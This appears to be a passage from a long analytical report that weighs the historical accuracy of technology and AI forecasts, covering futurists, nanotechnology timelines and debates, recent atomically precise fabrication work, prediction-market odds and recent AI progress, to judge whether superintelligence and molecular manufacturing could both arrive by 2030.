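The blogger Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion in 2022. He chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Many were too vague or too far in the future to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The 86% that Kurzweil's admirers quote comes from counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".

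Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they graded different people. Luu's futurists were famous for bold visions of the future, while Karnofsky deliberately avoided people famous for prediction. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still do significantly better than his futurists if the grading were stricter.

They also treat doubtful cases differently. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and he would exclude some predictions that Arb marked as right. One of these only raised questions about how computers might affect professional sport, and another said something "may well" happen. Luu gives no credit for a statement that couldn't have turned out false. This is a fair criticism, and it suggests even the last column of the table is somewhat generous.

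Their dispute over Kurzweil shows how much the result depends on how the verdicts are combined. Volunteers graded 105 predictions that he made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky cites their results, in which verdicts of "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. Of all the verdicts pooled together, 12% were "true". But the volunteers skipped many predictions, so pooling gives more weight to the predictions that more volunteers graded. Luu instead averaged the verdicts on each prediction, and found that only three of the 105 averaged close to "true".

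The hardest disagreement to settle is about what success rate to compare a forecaster's record against. Suppose 10 of a writer's 20 predictions come true. That is an astonishing record if informed people at the time would have given each prediction a 10% chance, and so expected two successes, but it is no better than expected if they would have given each a 50% chance. Nobody asked for such estimates at the time, so Karnofsky has to make his own rough judgment, and he thinks getting about half right is very good for predictions as unobvious as Asimov's. Luu looks at which predictions succeeded. Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull ones, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants by 2019, so Luu gives him no credit for the boldness of his failed predictions.

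Luu's rules fit the 2030 prediction better, because it has a deadline and would be wrong even if it missed narrowly. Karnofsky's are more useful for judging whether a technology is likely to arrive eventually. Someone who forecast APM for 2030 and saw it arrive in 2036 would have been wrong about the date but right that APM would arrive, which is more important.

### Short horizons, confidence and dates

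Technology forecasts tend to do better over shorter periods. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Forecasts for one to five years ahead did no better than those for six to ten. Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts, but allowed them a larger margin of error. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a 30-year forecast to within nine.

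The psychologist Philip Tetlock has better data on short horizons, because his forecasters gave probabilities on carefully worded questions. Muehlhauser found that their accuracy fell towards chance as the horizon lengthened, but by less than he had assumed from the common claim that Tetlock's experts did no better than chance five years out. Most of the questions concerned politics and economics, such as whether a party would keep its majority, so the results are a poor guide to whether an invention will work.

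Confident forecasts of dramatic change have done badly as a group, as *The Year 2000* shows, and Luu lists excessive certainty among the most common faults of the futurists he reviewed. But it can work very well to forecast confidently that something dramatic won't happen. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. At least one win was lucky, because he had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

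Caplan chose his opponents, so his record doesn't prove that scepticism is generally safe. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those 50 years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. Experts in the subject did no better than other people. Luu thinks expertise does help, and cites the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions about computing right. But Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so Wise's evidence is stronger on this point.

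Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early, and Mullins found the same. Of the events that RAND's experts predicted in 1964, those that did happen came about six years sooner than predicted.

These findings leave out every event that hadn't happened by the time of the study. Mullins could calculate a timing error for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. If half of those 236 events came later than forecast, and the other 187 forecasts also count as late, then roughly 72% of the forecasts named too early a date. Forecasters also sometimes postpone their dates. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he was giving 2029, so in 15 years his date had moved 18 years later.

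### What the graded lists leave out

A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise. Luu found that almost all of the futurists he reviewed advertised their successes and passed over the rest. People also remember bold forecasts both when they come true and when they fail, so a few famous examples can support either side. The studies above reduce this bias by grading whole lists of predictions, but someone still had to choose the books, and the grades exclude forecasts too vague to check.

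A bigger gap is that hit rates leave out technologies nobody predicted. A hit rate is the share of predicted technologies that arrived, so a forecaster could score 100% while missing the most important invention of the century. Kott and Perconti did not measure how many of the technologies that arrived had been predicted, and they call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile phones and computers as examples of technologies whose success surprised even some of their developers. The graded lists can therefore make technological progress look slower than it was, because they include failed predictions but leave out unpredicted successes.

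The long list of failed forecasts shows that people are bad at predicting which technologies will arrive and when. Much could still change by 2030, and an unforeseen technology could prove as important as superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology.

### Applying the record to a forecast four years out

The closest available figure is the 38% success rate for technology forecasts of one to five years, but it would be a mistake to use it as the chance of ASI by 2030. Kott and Perconti note that most short-term technology forecasts serve business purposes. Companies need them to plan investments and products, which are usually far less ambitious than ASI or APM. The forecasts were also scored differently. Under the 30% rule, an event forecast for four years ahead had to happen within about 14 months of the forecast date, so an early arrival could count as a failure, whereas it would count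 as a success for the 2030 prediction.

It would be equally wrong to multiply Albright's 80% for computing by 50% for other fields to get a 40% chance of both, because those forecasts had 33 years to come true and covered things as modest as satellite television.

The record justifies discounting forecasts made with near certainty. Kahn and Wiener were about 90% confident in their forecasts, but only 45% came true, even with a third of a century allowed. The nanotechnology half of the prediction deserves a larger discount, because forecasts of physical technologies have been less accurate and because these technologies take so long to develop. Kott and Perconti say that a major American weapons programme commonly takes about 20 years from concept to first use, and that the underlying science often takes another ten or more. At that pace, a machine due in 2030 should already exist as an advanced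 prototype.

Moderate and low probabilities are much harder to check against this record. Hardly any of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so there is no large collection of 10% or 1% forecasts about technology decades ahead that would show how often such events happened. A sceptic who gives the double prediction a 1% chance therefore has no better track record to cite than a believer who gives it 20%. These studies also can't test the believers' main argument, because human researchers developed every technology in them at human speed.

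## What was predicted of nanotechnology and what has been built

People have been predicting in print when atomically precise manufacturing (APM) will arrive since the 1990s. Most of the predicted dates have passed, and nobody has built a nanofactory. Why those predictions failed matters for the 2030 prediction, because an ASI might remove some of the obstacles the forecasters overlooked but not others.

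### The dated forecasts

The earliest writers were fairly careful about dates. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a popular 1991 book by Drexler and his co-authors, said that nobody knew when nanotechnology would arrive and that timetables "can only be guessed at". In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle also said he didn't know, but added that molecular manufacturing would have to arrive by about 2010 or 2020 if computers were to keep improving at their usual pace. *How long?* (2008), a blog post that repeats his argument, gives a "2010 to 2020 time frame".

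Yudkowsky was about 20 when he guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Some later writers credit him with a much more precise forecast. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical essay, reports that he gave a 70%+ chance of human extinction from nanotechnology and expected it between 2003 and 2015. In his original message, which den Otter (1999) quotes in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" but did not attribute the other 70% to nanotechnology alone. He separately predicted "nanowar" before 2015, and in 2003 at the earliest, but gave no probability that nanotechnology would arrive between those dates.

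The most confident dates came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes a forecast Phoenix made that August. People usually cite the group's later forecast from Treder's *Predicting the Future* (2006), but he had published it nearly two years earlier in *A Time to Prepare* (2005). That version included an extra date and assumed that the theory of molecular manufacturing was correct.

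Mihail Roco, who helped to set up the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, predicted four overlapping stages of development in Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*. The last was "molecular nanosystems", in which single molecules and small groups of molecules would work as separate devices, as proteins do in a cell. These systems would not have to manufacture anything, so they are a much less demanding target than APM. In *The long view of nanotechnology development*, Roco (2011) still expected nanotechnology to become a general-purpose technology by 2020.

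Two related sources come from people trying to build the technology. Zyvex Labs, a company founded to build an assembler, wrote the undated white paper *Molecular Nanotechnology* after June 1999. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix gave a conditional forecast to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published it in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

| Forecaster | Wording | Outcome by December 2026 |
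|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1997, in MIT Technology Review | "by about 2010 or 2020", if computers were to stay on schedule | Computers kept improving without APM |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | "no later than 2010" | Wrong |
| Zyvex Labs, after June 1999 | "almost certain" in "the next twenty years" | Wrong if written before late 2006 |
| Phoenix, 2003 | "very little doubt" within three decades, perhaps in ten years | Ten years was too soon; the main forecast runs to 2033 |
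| Freitas and Merkle, 2004 | "one to two decades is plausible" | Two decades have passed |
| Treder, 2005 | Might be real by 2010, "likely will by 2015, and almost certainly will by 2020" | Wrong |
| Treder, 2006 | "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020" | Wrong |
| Roco, in Scientific American | Molecular nanosystems "After 2015-2020" | Too loose to score |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015, in GiveWell | Possible "within a decade", given substantial investment and an agreed route | The investment did not come |

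If "almost certainly" means 95%, Treder's forecast for 2020 has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. The nine failures are not independent, however. Merkle was responsible for two of the forecasts and also worked at Zyvex, while Phoenix and Treder ran the same group. The forecasters all started from Drexler's designs, so a mistake about how hard those designs were to build would have made every date wrong.

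### Why the dates were wrong

Merkle got his dates from computer chips. He expected lithography, the printing of circuits with light, to reach its limits within about a decade. After that, he thought, smaller circuits would need every atom in the right place. He was estimating when the industry would need APM, not when anybody could build it. Chipmakers later found ways to keep improving lithography, partly by using light of much shorter wavelengths. Merkle called extrapolating trends "philosophically debatable" and warned that no law of nature kept the schedule from slipping.

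Yudkowsky also recalled a graph of the smallest pieces of material that people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He preferred an earlier date because scientists had already moved individual atoms. In early 2001 he told a mailing list that nanotechnology had moved far faster than he expected. But moving a few atoms in a laboratory is weak evidence of when machines will place trillions of them cheaply.

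Many early supporters also expected governments to rush to build APM once they understood its value. The US government spent billions on nanotechnology, but mostly on materials, electronics and basic science. According to the Foresight Institute, the amount that went directly to molecular nanotechnology "was nil". In 2015, when the federal nanotechnology budget was over $1.5 billion a year, GiveWell still found no focused effort to develop APM. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. Richard Jones, a physicist and one of Drexler's main critics, estimated that $150 million over ten years, about 1% of federal nanotechnology spending at the 2015 rate, would significantly enlarge the field.

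Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement about feasibility and the best route was holding back progress. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. Both could be right, since funders want evidence that a machine will work, and getting that evidence costs money. This partly excuses the missed dates, but several of the forecasts were unconditional, so the forecasters should have taken funding into account.

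A crude assembler would be a major scientific achievement, but for years it would probably make worse products than an ordinary factory, at a far higher price. Zyvex Labs recognised that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) needed an early product that customers wanted and could not get more cheaply another way. Chipmakers never had this problem, because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next.

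The hardest obstacle was the chemistry. Merkle estimated that an assembler would need an error rate below one in a billion and a few hundred million operations to copy itself. Taking 300 million operations as an example, we can compare that requirement with what chemistry and biology achieve:

| Process | Errors per operation | Expected errors in one copy |
|---|---|---|
| A very good chemical reaction | 1 in 100 | 3 million |
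| A ribosome making protein | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| DNA copying, with error correction | 1 in a billion | 0.3 |

The required speed was as far out of reach as the required accuracy. To copy itself in a day, the assembler would have to finish each operation in about 0.3 milliseconds, while a ribosome takes tens of milliseconds to add one amino acid. In 1997 a scanning probe microscope, which detects and moves atoms with a sharp tip, needed hours to arrange a few atoms. At one atom an hour, placing 300 million atoms would take about 34,000 years.

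Merkle knew about these problems and suggested starting with larger building blocks, of tens to thousands of atoms each. Assembly would then take fewer steps, each step could be less reliable, and blocks that dissolve in water would not need a vacuum. Much of the progress since then has come from building with DNA and proteins in this way, but it has not yet produced the stiff machines he wanted.

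### Could it work at all?

The best-known critic of APM was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article he made two objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction depends on many neighbouring atoms, and a nanoscale robot would not have room for enough fingers to control them all. The "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

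Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules, not loose atoms, and bring them together in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes already guide reactions without gripping each atom. Merkle's designs deal with stickiness by using a molecule that bonds more strongly to the product than to the tool. In one design, a pair of carbon atoms would bond to a diamond surface and break away from the oxygen atoms holding the pair. This would release far more energy than random thermal motion could supply to reverse the step.

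When Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water and so could never make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley thought Drexler was ignoring how complicated real reactions are.

Experiments have since supported Drexler on the narrow point that atoms do not always stick to the tool, at least in a carefully chosen case. In 2003 a team in Osaka removed a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, using only the mechanical force of a microscope tip. Smalley's broader doubt, that the method would work for a wide range of products, has not been resolved. The dispute was also partly about public relations. An editor at the magazine thought Smalley feared that nanotechnology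 would lose public support if people talked about its dangers, while the Foresight Institute accused him of misrepresenting Drexler's idea.

Another critic, the chemist David Jones, objected that single atoms would immediately react with air, water and one another. Merkle replied that his designs work in a vacuum or an inert gas, and that the machine keeps the reactive parts away from everything except their target. He compared this to a soldering iron, which does not burn the person holding the handle.

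Richard Jones, the physicist, made stronger objections in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. He accepted that Drexler's machines probably broke no physical law, but thought their supporters underestimated three things:

- **Random motion.** Heat makes molecules jostle constantly, so nanoscale parts would shake and bend too much for close-fitting machinery.
- **Sticky surfaces.** Surface forces are very strong at this scale, so moving parts might seize up.
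- **Lack of experience.** Silicon engineers have decades of know-how and a huge industry behind them, and Drexler's approach has neither.

Merkle's answer to random motion is to make the machines very stiff. For an arm that behaves like a spring, the typical error in position is

σ = √(*k*T / κ)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and κ is the stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. An arm 100 times softer would wander by 0.2 nanometres, enough to hit the wrong atom. This is why Merkle wanted diamond, and why soft biological machines would struggle to place single atoms.

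The calculation is a good reply to the objection about positioning, though it assumes that somebody can build the stiff arm. The objection about friction is harder to settle by calculation. Experimenters have made clean, flat sheets of graphite slide over each other with almost no friction, which shows that surfaces need not seize, but a gearbox has many more surfaces. The only good reply to the lack of experience is that an ASI might gain it faster than people would.

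Jones wanted to use random motion and stickiness, as living cells do. He thought that combining parts of cells with artificial structures was the most likely way to get powerful nanotechnology soon, and doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. Philip Moriarty, whose team tried to build with diamond, preferred the hard route but expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. So even the experts who think some form of APM is possible disagree about where to start.

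Two official reviews did not settle whether the technology is feasible. According to GiveWell, the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of the systems he proposed. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, but it gave the subject only two pages and seems to have had Drexler's earlier, looser ideas in mind. Snodin estimates a 20% to 70% chance that the technology is feasible, a range consistent with both views.

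### What researchers have built

In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used a scanning probe to move individual atoms, and soon spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. The atoms sat loosely enough to slide across the surface, so he was arranging them rather than joining them into a structure.

Zyvex never built its assembler, but since 2022 it has sold a machine that uses a scanning probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, drawing patterns less than a nanometre wide. Researchers can then add other atoms in the bare spots. Its main customers want to build quantum devices, for which a few well-placed atoms are valuable. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a processor with 11 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, made by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon this way. These devices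 are atomically precise, or close to it, but a large machine makes them slowly and on a flat surface.

The work closest to Merkle's plan comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an arm of the Canadian Bank Note Company. In 2025 its researchers reported a way to do chemistry on the tip of a probe, using specially designed molecules standing on a silicon surface as tools. One of these tools ended in a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms and repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off the tip. In 1997 Merkle had proposed a hydrogen-removing tool with the same kind of carbon end. It therefore took about 28 years to get from his published design to a reliable demonstration of one of the four tools he wanted, and the other steps, such as adding carbon, may be harder.

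Chemists have also made molecular machines that work in liquid. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that travelled along a track, picked up three amino acids in order and joined them together. The machine is arguably a primitive artificial ribosome, but it took about 12 hours to make each bond, while a real ribosome makes up to 20 a second. Each machine could also use its track only once.

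DNA is easier to design with because its strands pair up by simple rules. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that turns on a flat base when an electric field changes direction. It could carry molecules and tiny gold rods. But DNA is soft, and the arm positioned its load only to within nanometres, which is many times the width of an atom.

Protein design has advanced the most in recent years, largely because of AI. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle reported designing protein axles and rotors that assemble themselves, although nothing yet drove the rotors. In 2025, the laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. This was important because an enzyme has to hold its target correctly at every step, not just bind to it.

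These results separately cover much of what core APM needs: precise positioning, tools that make or break a chosen bond, and parts that assemble themselves. Nobody has combined them in one nanoscale machine that builds a useful product from small molecules, as a ribosome does. Snodin guessed that researchers had covered about 10% of the distance in 35 years. That guess predates the latest results, but even if they doubled the figure, most of the work would remain.

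The people GiveWell interviewed thought that dangerous APM would be very unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government developed it in a secret crash programme. If they are right, the absence of forerunners today, such as crude machines that build parts for better ones, is strong evidence that APM will not arrive by 2030 without help from ASI.

### What the market odds measure

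Forecasting sites have asked about APM in several ways, and the answers fit together badly.

| What would have to exist before 2030 | Probability | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that molecular nanotechnology is feasible, on Metaculus | 24% | December 2024 |
| Core APM, on Manifold | 14% | November 2025 |
| Consequential APM, on Manifold | 13% | May 2026 |

Consequential APM would require core APM and a great deal more. Yet the Manifold prices were 14% for core APM by 2030 and 13% for consequential APM. If both were right, there would be about a 93% chance of consequential APM by 2030 given core APM by then. That would mean going from a first working machine to cheap mass production almost immediately. The prices are six months apart, which could explain why they are so close, but the likelier explanation is that few people trade in either market. The core APM market had about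 16 traders.

The rules for core APM also vary in strictness. A product may have no more than one misplaced atom in a million, but the machine needs to form only 99.99% of its bonds correctly. A process that just met the bond standard would make about 100 mistakes in a million bonds, and its product would fail the atom standard unless the process could correct them. A strict judge could reject almost everything for decades, while a lenient one could rely on the easy protein criterion and accept an engineered ribosome next year.

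Manifold's description of the question cites Snodin's much lower estimate of a 1% to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 if transformative AI does not arrive first. Anyone who accepts that estimate and still gives consequential APM a 13% chance before 2030 must be relying almost entirely on AI to bring it about. The Metaculus figure also looks high. If there is a 45% chance that the technology is feasible, the middle of Snodin's range, then a 24% chance of proving it by 2030 implies that researchers have more than a 50% chance of finding the proof if the technology is feasible, which is a lot to expect in about five years. None of these figures is good enough to use as an estimate.

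### Does a failed nanotechnology forecast count against an AI forecast?

Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people warning about ASI, so people cite the dates he once predicted when arguing about whom to trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that his risk estimates should not get more weight than those of other well-informed thinkers. Its first example is his forecast that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly and kill everyone by default, a belief that helped motivate the founding of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garfinkel thought this forecast strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current view of AI. He also cited Yudkowsky's forecast that his own small team would probably build a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010.

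Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it was unfair to judge him by what he wrote at 20, especially when he had disowned everything he wrote before 2002. One compared it to digging up an old school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few students start an organisation and spend years working on the claim in their essay. Disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from the record, although learning from it should make the next one better. Yudkowsky has written at length about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel complained that this writing was mainly about how he had underestimated the difficulty of making AI safe, and contained little about his overconfident dates.

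Another reply was that original thinkers will always have mixed records, because people who make no bold claims can't get any wrong. On this view, readers should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still take his picture of the world seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that coming up with ideas is a different skill from judging how probable they are. Garfinkel's argument is stronger here, because we want to know how probable it is that both technologies will arrive by 2030.

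How much one miss should count depends on how the critic found it. Suppose a well-calibrated person gets one confident forecast in ten wrong, while an overconfident person gets half of them wrong. A miss on a forecast chosen at random is then five times as likely to come from the overconfident person. But Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked his examples. If a critic can search through ten forecasts, even the well-calibrated person has a 65% chance of having made at least one miss, and the overconfident person is almost certain to have made one. The critic is then only about 1.5 times as likely to find a miss if the person is overconfident. Garfinkel later said he should have explained how he chose the examples and either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it.

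The 1999 forecast also tested a different claim from the one Yudkowsky makes today. He then expected people to develop nanotechnology first, and wanted AI to arrive in time to protect them from it. Now he expects ASI to come first and develop the nanotechnology. But one part of his argument has hardly changed. In 1999 he wrote that about 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology "overnight", since laboratories could already make DNA and proteins to order. If he was right that only the design was missing, the fact that the technology did not arrive by 2010 shows only that people could not work the design out. The failed forecast is good evidence against his sense of timing, but almost no evidence about what an ASI could do.

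Doubting a forecaster is not a reason to doubt a whole field. In an April 2005 post on the think tank IEET's website, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology declined to say when, if ever, AI would match human thinking, because its members were not experts on AI. They felt safe saying that molecular manufacturing was likely soon, because they were experts on that. Two decades later, AI has advanced enormously, but molecular manufacturing has not arrived.

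## How AI forecasts have fared and what they say about superintelligence by 2030

The first predictions of human-level AI were far too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took 40 years. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating AI to be largely solved within a generation. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

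Recent forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake, at least about how well AI would do in tests.

### Forecasts from 2025, scored

The best evidence for this comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his forecasts, and those of superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public, with what had happened.

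| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
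| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two measures, Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so most panellists' forecasts were even further off than his. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. When an executive promised a result in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

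Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero can later climb quickly.

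The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, for a Brier score of 0.86.

His comparison is limited because he graded himself and only five of his formal forecasts could be scored. Three of those fell within his stated range, and two were much too slow. Another limit is that AI companies train their models to do well on tests like these. We can conclude that people underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear answers and how much customers would pay for it, but most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by now.

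### Why bold predictions about 2025 still failed

Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects notable AI predictions each year and grades the old ones. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that she graded, eight overestimated AI and one, her own, underestimated it. The critic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four tasks from a list of hard ones by the end of 2025. The remaining prediction, about training methods, was partly right.

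Some forecasts missed badly. One forecaster thought that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another expected a score of 75% on a very difficult exam, but the best model got about 37%. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he expected superintelligence that year or "next year for sure", and the end of 2026 is now less than a month away.

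A few of the grades are debatable. Taylor marked Dario Amodei wrong for saying in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One of her readers replied that the grade depends on whose code Amodei meant and how you count it, though he too thought Amodei was probably wrong.

Taylor and Todd can both be right because they graded different kinds of forecast. Todd mostly looked at how typical members of a group answered a fixed question. Taylor looked at claims that people chose to make in public, and she points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

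The AI commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this as false, but AI solved one about nine months after McLau's deadline, while the median researcher in the survey was off by 28 years. Scoring strictly by the deadline counts McLau's bold forecast as a failure, even though his picture of the next two years was much better than the experts'.

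A confident claim that ASI will exist by 2030 is more like the claims Taylor collected than a panel's median answer. Her results are a good reason to doubt the exact date and the confidence, but they are much weaker evidence that ASI is decades away, because some of the failed predictions were only months too early.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a year, gave figures for specific dates, and its authors have been checking them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 80%, a development that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 15.

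According to Todd, Anthropic was making about $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the scenario in mid-2026, and surveys showed much less public concern about AI than in the scenario.

The average also included a weak result on the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, which is how much AI speeds up researchers. When the estimated pace was still 65%, the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, the speed-up for researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

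That changed in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that this estimate put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance that progress would accelerate in this way.

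So far, events have tested only the scenario's less dramatic claims. Its most dramatic ones are about 2027, when AI is supposed to take over research entirely. Even if the forecast is close to right about steady growth, it could still be wrong about explosive growth.

### What forecasters expect now

Most current forecasts are for milestones below ASI. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both give dates for the automated coder, but the other forecasts in the table below are each for a different milestone.

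| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | ASI | 2034 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
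| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | AGI, on several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

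The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the combined market figure comes from its December 2025 post. Legg and Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind, gave their estimates in remarks that Digg and The Free Press Journal reported. The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century.

Some companies have set nearer dates. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely, and anyone will be able to judge within a few months. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

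The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal in a year. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed superintelligence to 2034, and that Kokotajlo now expected things to happen around 2030. By April his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over all of AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but if one report can move a careful forecaster's median by three years, other people should allow for an error at least that large in any single date.

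### How far to trust the November shift

METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their best guess was that progress had doubled in speed, but they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* They ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

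*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most careful reply. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that people were changing their forecasts too much. METR had not ruled out growth in the computing power used for *experiments*. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, one model of AI research predicts a 1.24-fold speed-up with no extra help from AI.

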